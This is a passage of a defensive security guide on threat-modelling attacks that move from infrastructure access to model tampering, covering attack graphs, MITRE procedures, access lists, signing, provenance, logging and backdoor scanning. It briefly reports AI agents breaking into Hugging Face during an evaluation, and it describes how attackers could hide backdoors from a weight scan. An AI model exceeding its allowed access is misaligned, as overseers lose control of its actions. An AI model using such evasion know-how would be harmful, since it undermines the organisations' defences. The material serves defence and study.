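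A Bayesian network can represent such dependence. It is a graph in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it, so the analyst can add "the bank is careless with its keys" as a cause of both routes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses these networks for crimes in which attackers use AI as a tool, and the same method would work for attacks on a model. Suppose the bank is equally likely to be careless or careful. The two routes succeed with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.18 if it is careless, and 0.05 and 0.02 if it is careful. The averages are still 0.15 and 0.10, but the probability of the whole chain falls slightly, from 0.0705 to about 0.068. The disadvantage is that the analyst has to guess more numbers.

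Attacks on models pose a different problem because they can succeed partially. An intruder either has a storage key or doesn't, but an altered classifier might approve 40% or 95% of the payments the attacker chose. An attack graph has only one node for "the attacker can change the classifier's answers", so the analyst has to decide how large a change counts as success.

Published success rates are hard to use as inputs for the same reason. PoisonedRAG's 97%, for example, is a rate per question, not the probability that an attack on a company succeeds. Suppose an altered classifier passes each chosen payment with probability 0.4, independently of the others. A fraudster who makes ten payments will get at least one through with probability $1 - 0.6^{10} \approx 0.994$, and will get four through on average. If the fraudster needs one particular payment to pass, the probability is 0.4. The analyst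 can use a separate node for each level of success that matters, or estimate the expected loss.

### When rankings survive the errors

The best defence of the method is that a bank mainly needs to decide which control to adopt first, and an order of priority can be right even if every probability is wrong. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the probabilities of the notebook route and the leaked-key route. When the bank halves the success of phishing, the probability of write access changes from

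$$r_2 + r_1(1 - r_2) \quad \text{to} \quad r_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}r_1(1 - r_2).$$

The second figure is always at least half of the first, so the phishing training can't reduce the likelihood of the chain by more than half. Checking signatures reduces it to a twelfth, whatever the values of $r_1$, $r_2$ and the chance of passing validation. The bank can therefore prefer the signature check without knowing how often its staff fall for phishing, as long as it is confident that the check stops more than half of the altered files. The same holds if both routes depend on a single key.

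This argument holds only if the options differ greatly, and the difference is much smaller in the example by Bitton and colleagues. Their 2021 preprint gives two probabilities for an attack with "low" performance, 0.71 in the general formula and 0.35 in the worked example. The 0.71 is probably a mistake, since a less effective attack should be less likely to succeed. But using it in place of 0.35 raises the risk of the combined chain from 0.100 to 0.203, just above the 0.201 of the path without a break-in, and the company would then deal with the combined chain first. When results are this close, a defender should treat the two paths as equally urgent.

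Adding a missing route to the graph can also reverse a ranking, even one with a wide margin. Suppose the phished data scientist's login lets the intruder edit the training data with probability 0.8. The bank's own pipeline then trains a poisoned model and, if the model passes validation (probability 0.5, as before), signs it and puts it into service. Signature checks do not stop this route because the signature is genuine. If the other figures stay the same, the chance that an altered model enters service is now 17.1%. Signature checks reduce it to 12.4%, whereas halving the probability that phishing succeeds reduces it to 10.0%. Write access to the artifact store was a cut point only because the earlier graph left out the training data.

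Attackers can also change their methods once a control is in place. An intruder who learns that the bank checks signatures may go after the signing key or the training data, so the probabilities of those routes will rise. The bank should therefore recompute the graph with each proposed control included and find the new most likely route. It should also vary the inputs over their plausible ranges and check whether the same control still ranks first. If the ranking depends on one uncertain number, such as how often validation catches an altered model, the bank can measure that number on its own system before spending money on either control.

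## Building one threat model for both layers

An attack graph includes only recorded permissions and connections, and a hand-drawn flow includes only the routes somebody thought of. Threat modelling is the usual way to collect this knowledge from the people who have it. A team answers four questions about a system: what are we working on, what could go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job?

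MITRE has published a threat-modeling procedure that uses ATT&CK. It suits ordinary infrastructure, and with some additions analysts can also use it to find where access to infrastructure would let an attacker manipulate a model.

### MITRE's procedure

*Threat Modeling with ATT&CK* (Schechter, Ballard and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the procedure on an invented medical device, an ankle monitor that warns of strokes and sends its readings to a phone app and a cloud service. The analysts start by collecting documents and finding the people who know the system. They can find these people through a "pre-mortem", in which they imagine that the system has failed and ask whom they would call.

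Next, they write down the system's purpose and the tasks it must perform, and draw a data-flow diagram. The diagram shows the components, the data that moves between them, and the boundaries where one party has to trust another. They treat a component as critical if the most important tasks depend on it.

The analysts draw an attack tree to find out what could go wrong, with the attacker's goal (in this case, a patient's location) at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath. They match each step to an ATT&CK technique where they can, and add techniques that real attackers have used against the same technology or industry. They decide which threats matter most, compare them with the protection already in place, and repeat the exercise from time to time.

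The team consults the catalogue only after drawing the system and thinking about attacks on it, and keeps steps in the tree even when they match no catalogued technique. This makes the procedure a good starting point for machine learning, where the catalogues still have gaps.

### Drawing everything that determines the output

A model's diagram should contain everything that can change its answers. The easiest way to draw it is to start with an answer and work back. For the bank's fraud classifier, this leads to the weights and the registry entry, then to the training data, the labels, the training code and any base model.

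Teams are more likely to forget the settings. Suppose the classifier gives each payment a score from 0 to 1, and the bank blocks payments that score above 0.8. Someone who raises this threshold to 0.99 lets a lot of fraud through without changing the model. The classifier may also look up a customer's past payments before it scores a new one, so those records belong in the diagram too.

The diagram should also show parts that belong to a supplier. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) recommends including the collection of training data even when a company uses a model that somebody else trained. The company may be unable to inspect that step, but it can at least record the dependency.

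The team then has to pick out the critical components. Schechter and colleagues suggest asking, among other things, what would happen if each asset went offline. That question understates the importance of training data, because the bank's classifier would keep working if its training data disappeared for a day. The team should also ask what would happen if someone changed an asset's contents while it stayed online. By that test, the training data, the threshold and the registry entry are all critical.

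### Listing who can write and who can read

The next document is a list of every person, program and pipeline that can write to each critical component or read it. A cloud provider's permission page gives only part of the answer, because many identities act on somebody else's orders. Let $W(x)$ be the identities that can write to component $x$ directly, and let $K(i)$ be those that can make identity $i$ do what they want. The full list $C(x)$ is the smallest set for which

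$$C(x) = W(x) \cup \bigcup_{i \in C(x)} K(i).$$

Suppose the permission page for the bank's model file lists three identities: the release pipeline, an old backup job and the storage key in the data scientist's notebook. Fifteen engineers can change the pipeline's code, two operators can edit the backup job, and eight data scientists can open the notebook. If nobody belongs to two of these groups, 25 people have a route to the model file, and an intruder needs only one of their logins. If code review blocked unapproved changes to the pipeline, a single engineer's login would no longer be enough, because each change would need a colleague's approval.

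The team should make the same list for read access, to find possible crossings that rely on reading. More people usually have read access than write access, and owners tend to grant it more freely.

If an AI coding assistant can change the training repository, anybody whose text the assistant reads might be able to steer it, including a stranger who files a bug report. The attackers behind the Trivy compromise tried prompt injection on coding assistants. A cautious team will therefore include in the assistant's $K(i)$ everyone who writes text the assistant reads.

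The cloud administrators can export $W(x)$ from their systems. To find $K(i)$, somebody has to ask the owner of each pipeline, job and notebook who can change it. This is probably the slowest part of the procedure, and it is the part where security staff and machine-learning staff most need each other's help.

### Backwards to entry points and forwards to harm

The team can now draw the attack tree. Its top is an effect on the model, such as "the classifier passes payments of the attacker's choice". Under it go the components whose alteration or theft would produce the effect, then the identities that control them, and then the ways in which an outsider could take over one of those identities. A branch ends at an entry point, something an outsider can reach without any special access. Part of the bank's result might look like this:

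| Component | Power the attacker needs | Who has it, directly or indirectly | Possible entry points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model file | Overwrite | Release pipeline, backup job, anyone who can open the notebook | A phishing email; a leaked key |
| Blocking threshold | Edit | Fraud analysts, administrators of the settings page | A fraud analyst's stolen password |
| Training labels | Add or change | Staff who handle disputed payments, an outside labelling firm | False claims by customers; a break-in at the labelling firm |
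| Training code | Change | Engineers, the coding assistant | A stolen access token; text that the assistant reads |
| Copy of the weights | Read | Everyone who can write to the file, the serving machine, the monitoring team | A flaw in the serving software |

The threshold and label rows are the interesting ones because neither requires an attacker to reach the cloud bucket. An intruder can let the fraud through with a fraud analyst's stolen password, and a customer can make false claims without breaking in at all. Schechter and colleagues drew their tree with Attack Flow's drawing tool, but they say ordinary presentation software also works.

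The team then works forwards from the top of the tree to the harm. The bank needs to know which decision uses the altered answer, whether a person checks it, how soon someone would notice, and who would bear the loss. If the payment system acts on the classifier's answer automatically, the first sign of trouble may be a customer's complaint weeks later. The fraud department can supply these facts, which the people who run the classifier often lack.

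The harm is harder to quantify. Von der Assen and colleagues have experts estimate ranges for the number of harmful events and the cost of each, then simulate 100,000 outcomes. In a trial at a law firm, the experts expected between zero and five episodes of lost customers over ten years, each costing between 100,000 and 500,000 Swiss francs. The simulation's middle result was about 1.8 million francs. Multiplying the midpoints (2.5 episodes at 300,000 francs) gives 750,000, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. A bank that uses such a tool should do the same rough check before showing managers the result.

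### Adding techniques and setting priorities

Once the tree is complete, the security staff label its steps with techniques from ATT&CK and ATLAS and look for any the team missed. They can search ATT&CK for groups and campaigns that have attacked banks, and filter it by the technology the bank uses. For evidence, they should go back to the first report of an incident, because later accounts can be wrong. The survey *Towards Secure MLOps*, for instance, describes ShadowRay as a theft of more than $1 billion worth of data, but Oligo estimated that the machines the attackers might have compromised were worth almost a billion dollars.

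Schechter and colleagues then score each technique for theory (whether it could happen here) and evidence (whether anybody has done it). Seven factors count towards theory, including a laboratory demonstration, a suitable software flaw and a link to a critical asset. Six count towards evidence, including use by a group that attacks the same industry and use in a relevant campaign within the last 90 days. Techniques that score well on both get high priority, and those that score well on only one get medium priority. For example, stealing the ankle monitor's data over Bluetooth had strong support in theory but little evidence, so it got medium priority.

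This scoring puts the crossing step at a disadvantage. Replacing the bank's model file meets at least five of the seven theory factors: researchers have described such attacks, testers have overwritten model files, the file is a critical asset, and it is a choke point in both the diagram and the tree. The step meets none of the evidence factors under its ATLAS label, and one under its ATT&CK label because of APT38's attacks on banks. Schechter and colleagues gave Valid Accounts six points for theory and three for evidence. A team short of time might therefore study the stolen login and never get to the model file replacement it makes possible.

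Schechter and colleagues say the scores are only a rough guide, and they allow each piece of evidence to carry more weight where evidence is scarce. A simpler remedy is to review every route that reaches a crossing, whatever its evidence score. Altered models may go unnoticed, so a low score is a poor measure of how often attackers try to alter them.

A later step has a more serious problem. To show the remaining risk for each technique, Schechter and colleagues add a threat score, from 1 (strong theory and strong evidence) to 5 (neither), to the number of protective measures that apply. A low total should mean a serious threat with little protection. In their example, Valid Accounts has five measures, so it totals 6 or 7, depending on whether its evidence counts as strong. But a threat with no theory, no evidence and one measure also totals 6. The number of measures outweighs the threat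 score, and the sum counts weak and strong measures equally. It's better to keep the two numbers separate.

The protective measures in that example come from a list that links 48 Azure security features to ATT&CK techniques. The list dates from June 2021 and doesn't cover ATLAS, so if the bank looks up a step that alters a model and finds nothing, an Azure feature may still protect against that step.

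### The documents and who supplies them

The work produces a handful of documents, and most of them need information from more than one team:

| Step | Document | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Define the purpose | One page on what the model decides and what must not happen | The manager whose department relies on the model |
| Draw the system | Data-flow diagram that includes every part that determines the output | Machine-learning team, with storage locations from the platform team |
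| List access | Table of who can write to and read each critical component, directly or indirectly | Platform team for permissions; owners of pipelines and notebooks for indirect control |
| Work backwards | Attack tree down to entry points | Security team, with machine-learning staff present |
| Work forwards | Short account of each harm, how soon someone would notice and who would lose money | Fraud department or other users of the output |
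| Label and prioritise | List of techniques with catalogue versions, sources and reasons for the ranking | Security team |
| Decide | Log with an owner, a decision and a date for each threat | The manager who accepts the remaining risk |
| Review | Record of what changed and what the team got wrong | Everyone above |

Schechter and colleagues recommend a chart that shows who is responsible for each task, who is accountable for it, and whom to consult or inform. Each critical component should have one accountable person. Otherwise the platform team may assume that the machine-learning team checks the model file, while the machine-learning team assumes that the storage is secure.

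They also recommend at least two meetings, one at the start and one to present the draft while there is still time to correct it. The second meeting matters more here than for an ordinary system, because someone from the machine-learning team may look at the diagram and remember a nightly script that copies models between folders.

The last question, whether the team did a good job, gets the least attention. Schechter (2024) summarizes the procedure in *Turn Your Threat Model to Supermodel with ATT&CK* and calls this question out of scope for the Center's work, although the full guide suggests periodic reviews. Scheduled reviews aren't enough for a machine-learning model, so the team should also repeat the relevant steps when the company changes the base model, adds a data source, starts retraining automatically or gives an agent new permissions. One easy way to test the access list is to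 pick a component at random, check its actual permissions and count the names missing from the list.

### What other methods find at the crossing step

**STRIDE-AI**, by Mauri and Damiani, adapts STRIDE, a long-established checklist, to machine learning. The name stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For a stored model, tampering covers a crossing by writing, and information disclosure covers a crossing by reading. The checklist doesn't prompt the analyst to connect these with the stolen password that made them possible. Von der Assen and colleagues, who were proposing a rival tool, criticise STRIDE-AI because analysts must match threats to assets by hand, and because its designers evaluated it on one case without users. Both points matter to a company that has no specialist.

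The rival tool **ThreatFinderAI** automates the matching. The user draws the system with 72 ready-made symbols for AI assets, then picks the asset and the security property that matter most. The tool looks up threats in ATLAS and in collections from the EU's cybersecurity agency and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, and the user decides which to keep.

Von der Assen and colleagues tested the tool on a platform for sharing clinical data. Four experts, two in conventional security, one in AI security and one in data science, had already found 44 threats by hand. Seven people without security knowledge then used the tool on the same system. According to the experts, four of the seven found all the relevant threats: two data scientists, a software graduate and a pharmacist. The seven users' ratings of the tool's usability averaged 62 out of 100 and ranged from 45 to 85.

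The result is encouraging but less impressive than it sounds, because the tool's collection of 96 threats already included all 44 that the experts had found. A user who accepted every suggestion would have missed none of them. The study doesn't report how many irrelevant threats the participants kept, and no comparison group worked without the tool. According to the paper's summary, participants identified all potential threats, but only four participants did.

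ThreatFinderAI has a weakness at the crossing step. It finds threats by the type of asset and the stage of the model's life cycle and doesn't use a list of who has access, so it would suggest the same threats to a stored model whether three people or three hundred could overwrite it.

The law firm's trial shows how an analysis can leave out a crossing between the two layers. The firm wanted a hosted language model to draft objection letters from its customer records, which were already in a cloud system. The threat-modeling tool listed data theft from that system, but the team set this threat aside because the firm already knew about it, and concentrated on what was new. However, the new design would also have given a break-in to that system a new effect, because anyone who could edit a customer record could write part of the model's input. The tool didn't highlight threats to the records'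 integrity because the firm had named confidentiality as its goal, reasoning that an adviser would check every letter. That decision was reasonable as long as the advisers keep reading the letters carefully.

*Towards Secure MLOps* sorts attacks into seven categories by the part of the machine-learning pipeline they affect. It is a good source of ideas for the attack tree because it covers the pipeline from data collection to the running service. However, it treats access abuse and model integrity as separate categories, which splits up chains that combine them. The survey discusses Microsoft's Azure exercise once for its use of valid accounts and again for the theft of model files to craft deceptive inputs. Readers have to work out for themselves that one led to the other.

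*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), from the network company Cisco, has the broadest list. It sets out 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques, and covers harmful content as well as attacks. Credential theft, training-data poisoning and backdoors fall under three separate objectives. Judging by the names, no entry covers overwriting a model in the victim's own storage. The entries for model theft concern reconstructing a model or its data, for instance through repeated queries, and none plainly covers copying the model file with a stolen key. A team relying on this list alone could miss both kinds of crossing.

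Chang and colleagues compare their framework with others on seven points and give their own full marks on each. They give ATLAS a "no" for systems with several agents and tools, although MITRE had added techniques concerning agents' memory, configuration and tools three months earlier. Companies should treat such a comparison as advertising, since Chang and colleagues are scoring their own framework.

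### What surveys show about practice

Most security teams already know ATT&CK. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2020 survey of security professionals from 325 large and medium-sized enterprises in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In the survey, 81% of the enterprises used ATT&CK, and 57% of respondents called it helpful for finding gaps in the security tools they had deployed. These figures don't show that the companies knew their own systems well enough to say who could overwrite a model.

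Companies are much less confident about AI. Chang and colleagues cite 2025 Cisco research in which 29% of companies considered themselves fully equipped against AI threats and 33% had a formal plan for guiding staff through AI adoption. Cisco sells security products, and a company's opinion of its own readiness is weak evidence of how ready it is. "AI threats" could also mean anything from tampering with a model to employees pasting secrets into a chatbot.

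Machine-learning staff may not know how to do threat modelling. None of the seven participants in the ThreatFinderAI study, including the two data scientists who worked with AI in practice, had heard of any threat-modelling tool. Seven people are too few to prove much, but a company should probably plan for this. Someone from security will have to explain the procedure at the first meeting and lead the group in drawing the diagram, while the machine-learning staff supply most of its content.

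### Known attacks and unknown ones

Critics object that a threat model built on catalogues prepares a company only for attacks that have already happened. Chang and colleagues write that ATLAS "relies on documented attacks rather than forward-looking scenarios". This is slightly unfair, because ATLAS includes techniques that only researchers have carried out, but it still leaves out attacks that nobody has tried and published.

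The objection is stronger for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In 2023, Ee and colleagues found that ATLAS had limited detail on risks specific to these models, and recommended adding tactics such as the compromise of training pipelines. MITRE has added a great deal since then. Ee and colleagues also point out that a catalogue of attacks covers only harm that an adversary causes, however many entries it has. They advise developers to start with a list of essential activities, such as governance and protection against insiders, because this was the most detailed of the approaches they compared. These activities can also help against unknown threats.

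Backward analysis answers much of this. When the bank lists who can overwrite its model file, the backup job appears because of its permissions, so the bank doesn't need ATLAS or any record of a past attack to find it. The analysis also covers mistakes, because an operator who can replace the model on purpose can also do so by accident. A list of essential activities would include access control, but wouldn't show that this job has too much access.

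The reply has limits. A Rowhammer attacker, for example, needs no permission to write to the weights, so a list of permissions would not include the attacker. Backward analysis can find unexpected people with known kinds of access, but a team would think of an unexpected kind of access like Rowhammer only if somebody had read the research or found the technique in a catalogue.

For frontier models, working forwards from a change to its harms is harder than working backwards to who could make it. A fraud classifier gives one of two answers, and the bank can trace what follows from each. A general-purpose model can write almost anything, and with tools it can also act, so nobody can list every harm that could follow from changing it. The developer can still list who is able to change the weights or the system prompt. That list has to include the developer's own agents, since OpenAI's agents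 broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. Ee and colleagues had already suggested in 2023 that capable AI systems might be the adversary. The team can list an agent with credentials like any other identity and trace what it could reach without first deciding what it might try to do.

The objection therefore holds for a team that starts from the matrix and ticks off techniques, but it is much weaker for a team that starts from its own system and uses the matrix to look for what it missed.

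### A shorter version for small firms

Schechter writes that organisations of any size can use MITRE's procedure, but the companies that helped to develop it include Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Verizon Business. The full guide suggests reviewing up to 22 kinds of document, from disaster recovery plans to policies on external drives, and a firm with ten employees won't have most of them.

If such a firm only sends questions to a hosted model, the supplier looks after the weights and the training. The firm still controls the system prompt, any documents or records it adds to a question, the software that passes text to and from the model, and its key to the supplier's service. An intruder who gets into the firm's accounts can change most of what the model receives.

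The full procedure is worth the effort if the firm fine-tunes a model on its own data, lets the model change records or send money, or acts on answers that nobody checks. Otherwise, one meeting and a single page should be enough:

1. Write down what the firm uses the answers for, and the worst wrong answer that could go unnoticed for a week.
2. List everything that reaches the model with a question: the system prompt, documents, customer records, earlier messages and settings. Include any program that sits between the firm and the supplier.
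3. Beside each item, name the people, programs and outside companies that can change it. Name everyone who can read the key as well.
4. For each name, ask how a stranger could act under it, for example with a reused password or through a public web form.
5. Remove access that nobody needs, and give one person the job of checking the system prompt for unexpected changes.
6. Repeat the exercise when the firm changes supplier, connects a new source of text or lets the model use a new tool.

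The firm can draw the supplier as a single box. It can't list who has access inside the supplier, but it can note whether the contract requires the supplier to announce changes to the model and report break-ins. If the contract requires neither, the firm could ask the model the same few dozen questions with known good answers each month. A sudden change in the answers would be a reason to investigate, though it wouldn't show whether the supplier had updated the model or someone had tampered with the prompt.

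## Controls, detection and rehearsal

Once the bank knows which people and programs can change its fraud classifier, it has to remove the access nobody needs and monitor the rest. It also has to practise detecting attacks and recovering from them.

### Controls at the crossing step

The bank can separate the right to train from the right to publish, so that the storage key in the data scientist's notebook can't be used to overwrite the classifier. Training jobs save new models in a holding area, and only the release pipeline, under its own account, can copy a model from there to the folder that the endpoint reads. In a draft outline of controls for AI systems, NIST (2026) suggests that training pipelines, the services that answer requests and monitoring agents not share identities, and that each identity be limited to specific data, model files and machines. Hawkins advises giving staff a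 separate account for work on training systems, with a second login factor and access tokens that expire.

Separating the training job from the release pipeline stops an intruder with a data scientist's login from replacing the approved file. It fails if the same engineers can edit the code for both. It also doesn't protect against poisoned training data, since the pipeline will publish a poisoned model that passes its tests.

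Signing protects the model after publication. The release pipeline calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file does, and signs it with a secret key. Before loading a model, the endpoint recalculates the hash, checks the signature with the matching public key, and refuses the file if the check fails. In the earlier attack-graph calculation, signing cut the attack's chance of success to about a twelfth.

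The bank has to sign the blocking threshold and the code that prepares each payment for the classifier, along with the model's weights. Otherwise an intruder could raise the threshold or edit the code. The signed package also needs a version number for the endpoint to check, or an intruder could restore an old model that has a genuine signature but misses newer kinds of fraud.

A signature proves who published a model and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't prove that the training data were clean. An intruder can defeat the signature check by stealing the signing key, by taking over the serving machine and switching the check off, or by flipping bits in memory with a Rowhammer attack.

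To protect the data as well, a company can record where each item came from and who has changed it (its provenance). *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and cyber-security agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends signing the original data and having everyone who revises it sign their revision. The changes go into a ledger that people can add to but not delete from. Before each training run, the training system checks the database's certificate, and if the check fails, the company stops the run and audits the data. An intruder with only a storage key could still alter a record, but the next run would not use it.

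Hashes also help with data from the web. Many public datasets are lists of links, and some of the linked domains have expired, so anyone who buys one can change what later users download. According to the NSA, an attacker can often buy control of enough of a dataset to poison it for about $1,000, and in one case $60 was enough. If the dataset's curator published a hash of each file, users can discard any file that no longer matches its hash.

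Provenance doesn't catch false data that arrive through a legitimate route. A customer's false claim about a disputed payment would get a valid signature from the employee who entered it. The NSA also suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" poisoned examples, but extra clean data made little difference in most of the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

File formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, stop the pickle-file attack that IBM's testers used, so an intruder can't use it to take over the serving machine and alter other models. But the intruder can still change the weights, so the format doesn't prevent them from replacing a model. Some models also come with their own program files, which can carry malicious code whatever format the weights are in.

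For system prompts, a company can keep every version in a repository, require a colleague's approval for changes, and configure the assistant to load only approved versions. Write access to the application's database, which CodeWall says it gained at McKinsey, would then not be enough to change the assistant's instructions. An intruder can still defeat this control by getting a change into the repository, as with Amazon Q, or by bypassing the review, as somebody did with Grok. Even then, the company can use the stored versions to see what changed and quickly restore the old text. Retrieved documents need similar protection.

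None of these measures reliably stops an intruder from copying a model in order to fool it. To guard against copying, Hawkins recommends limiting who can read the storage behind the registry and from which network addresses. He also recommends deleting old model files that nobody needs, but moving some of them to separate, restricted storage may be better, because the company will need a clean model if it discovers tampering.

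NIST has not yet finished a standard for this work. It is preparing "overlays", selections from its general catalogue of security controls with added advice for AI. The January outline gives draft advice on only eleven controls. It lists event logging, integrity checks, provenance and restrictions on who may make changes only as further candidates. NIST planned to publish the first two volumes as drafts by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027. But as of 20 October 2026, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists nothing newer than the January outline. The project has a new name because an executive order now requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

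### Detecting a chain from separate records

Suppose an intruder gets the notebook's storage key before the bank introduces these controls. On Monday, someone using the data scientist's account looks up the classifier's location in the registry. On Thursday, someone uses the key to write a file to the model's folder. The endpoint restarts that evening, and over the weekend the classifier blocks slightly fewer payments than usual.

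Each event could be innocent on its own. Data scientists often look up models, old scripts write to odd folders, and the number of blocked payments varies from week to week. Together, the events are suspicious because they concern the same model. Somebody found its location, its file changed without a release, and the bank's decisions changed after the endpoint loaded the changed file.

Some invented probabilities show how the bank could set its alarm. In a week without an attack, the chance of an unexplained registry lookup is 0.1, the chance of a write by an account other than the release pipeline is 0.2, and the chance of an unusual shift in decisions is 0.1. In a week with an attack, the chances are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5. If the signals are independent, the bank can choose between these rules:

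| Raise an alarm if the week contains | False alarms per year | Attacks noticed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one signal | About 18 | 99% |
| At least two signals | About 2.4 | 85% |
| All three signals | About 0.1 | 36% |

Requiring all three signals almost eliminates false alarms but misses most attacks, because a careful intruder may not cause a visible shift in decisions. Requiring two is a better compromise here. The signals won't be fully independent in practice, since an engineer who releases a model by hand, for example, could cause all three in an afternoon.

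Hawkins has published searches that join the storage and registry records. His search for replaced models on SageMaker finds any account and network address that listed the models, looked at one, and downloaded and uploaded files within 24 hours. It found the testers' own attack, but would miss the bank's intruder, who spent three days altering the copy, and anyone who used two addresses or already knew where the file was. The bank could avoid these gaps by comparing the file's hash with the one in the registry and raising an alarm whenever they differ.

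The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* describes a more general way to build rules from techniques that occur together. The method is useful for ambiguous techniques, such as logging in with a stolen key, where defenders need context to tell an attack from ordinary work. Cunningham (2026) advises teams to start with one or two such techniques and observe how false alarms, analysts' workload and missed attacks change.

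Shifts in a model's output are the hardest signal to interpret, and their speed is a weak guide to their cause. The NSA suggests that a gradual shift probably comes from drift, meaning that the model's inputs no longer resemble its training data, while an abrupt one more likely means an attack. But one of the NSA's own examples of drift, a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, could change a model's answers overnight, and an intruder who wants to go unnoticed will keep the change small.

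The bank can do better by sending the classifier the same few thousand stored payments every day. Drift affects new payments, but an unchanged classifier should give the old ones the same scores, apart from tiny rounding differences. If those scores change when nobody has released a new version, something in the system has changed. The test would miss a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in the stored payments. It is also less exact for a language model, which may word its answer differently each time.

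### Records and how long to keep them

Investigators can join records only if they still exist when somebody becomes suspicious. The bank can estimate the minimum period $R$ from its own delays:

$$R = t_{\text{wait}} + t_{\text{use}} + t_{\text{notice}}$$

Here $t_{\text{wait}}$ is the longest time between tampering and the next training run, $t_{\text{use}}$ is how long the resulting model stays in service, and $t_{\text{notice}}$ is how long fraud may go unnoticed. If the bank trains a new model every 90 days and customers report fraud up to 45 days late, $R$ is $90 + 90 + 45 = 225$ days, plus time to investigate. If the bank deletes its storage logs after 90 days, it could lose the evidence of poisoning just as the poisoned model goes into service.

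| Record | What it helps establish | Minimum period for the example bank |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and writes in the storage for models and data | Who copied or changed a file | 225 days plus the investigation |
| Logins and changes to accounts, keys and pipelines | How the intruder got access | 225 days plus the investigation |
| Hashes of the model and settings at each restart | What was actually in service | 225 days plus the investigation |
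| Inputs and outputs, or a sample of them | Which decisions changed | The same, if privacy rules allow it |
| Registry history, with the hash and approver of each version | Which file should have been in service | As long as the bank uses the model or any model built from it, plus 45 days and the investigation |
| Ledger of changes to training data | Who added or changed each example | As long as the bank uses any model trained on the data, plus 45 days and the investigation |

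Companies may have to keep the ledger for years, because every new model trained on the dataset can learn from a poisoned example left in it. A company with an assistant should also record which system prompt and documents the model received. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant recommends recording AI agents' use of access tokens, calls between applications, access to sensitive assets and outgoing network traffic. Companies should store all these records where the monitored accounts can't delete them.

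### Scanning weights for backdoors

A company with a trusted copy of its approved model can detect a replaced file by comparing hashes. It needs a backdoor scan if it has no trusted copy, for instance because it downloaded the model or trained it on data that may be poisoned.

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner has a language model generate text and looks for fragments of poisoned examples that the model has memorised. It then ranks recurring phrases as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. For a backdoor that writes insecure code, it found a working trigger in most of the six models tested. Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out frequent false alarms, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean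 model in five would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time.

The method is less promising when the trigger is a topic or style instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the sampling step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

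Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, proposes a scan that doesn't run the suspect model. It starts with the difference between the suspect's weights and those of the trusted base model, $\Delta W = W - W_{\text{ref}}$. For every token $t$ in the vocabulary, the scan calculates a score $s_t$ for how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that token. Ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens more than others, so the scan compares the score with its mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ across a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

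$$z_t = \frac{s_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

The scan removes punctuation and short fragments, then outputs the token with the highest $z_t$. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", that token was "ledger", out of 49,152 tokens.

On two small language models, the scan found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. It still succeeded in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker left the early layers unchanged, and in 10 of 12 when the attacker retrained those layers on clean data to hide that the backdoor training had skipped them. False alarms depended on how the clean comparison models had been trained. When their training settings differed from the suspect's, an earlier version of the scan flagged two of six clean models. Khilar removed these false alarms by rescaling the differences.

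But an attacker who knows how the scan works can defeat it. Khilar left more layers unchanged than the scan reads, then added other changes to those layers. The scan found none of the triggers in 16 such models, and when the added changes were random noise, the backdoor still worked every time. Training the model to keep its scan score low also hid the trigger, without weakening the backdoor or reducing ordinary accuracy. Khilar worked alone, using an artificial question-answering task and models with well under a billion weights. The scan also can't find a backdoor that was already in the base model, because subtracting the base weights removes it.

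Larger models may be harder to scan. Khilar cites earlier research on detecting poisoned adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model. Detection scores fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for models with 7 billion, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that an attacker can give some kinds of network a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights can detect. Their proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. An intruder who replaces a model file could in principle do this, but one who can only add training examples could not.

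Finding a trigger also doesn't remove the backdoor. When Khilar reset every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar gap between detecting a trigger and stopping its effect, in models that switched language after a trigger. Some internal signals could be used to identify the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while suppressing certain others could prevent it. Specialised training has weakened some backdoors even when defenders didn't know the trigger, but a company that has a clean model should restore it rather than try to repair the altered one.

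### Rehearsing an attack

Defenders can test their controls and alarms by imitating a known attack on their own systems, a practice called emulation. MITRE has begun to write emulation playbooks for AI. The first scenarios cover prompt injection against companies' chatbots, and the scripts let a team choose which model to test. According to Cunningham and Dotter, the code's public release and its integration into Caldera, MITRE's emulation software, were still planned as of May 2026.

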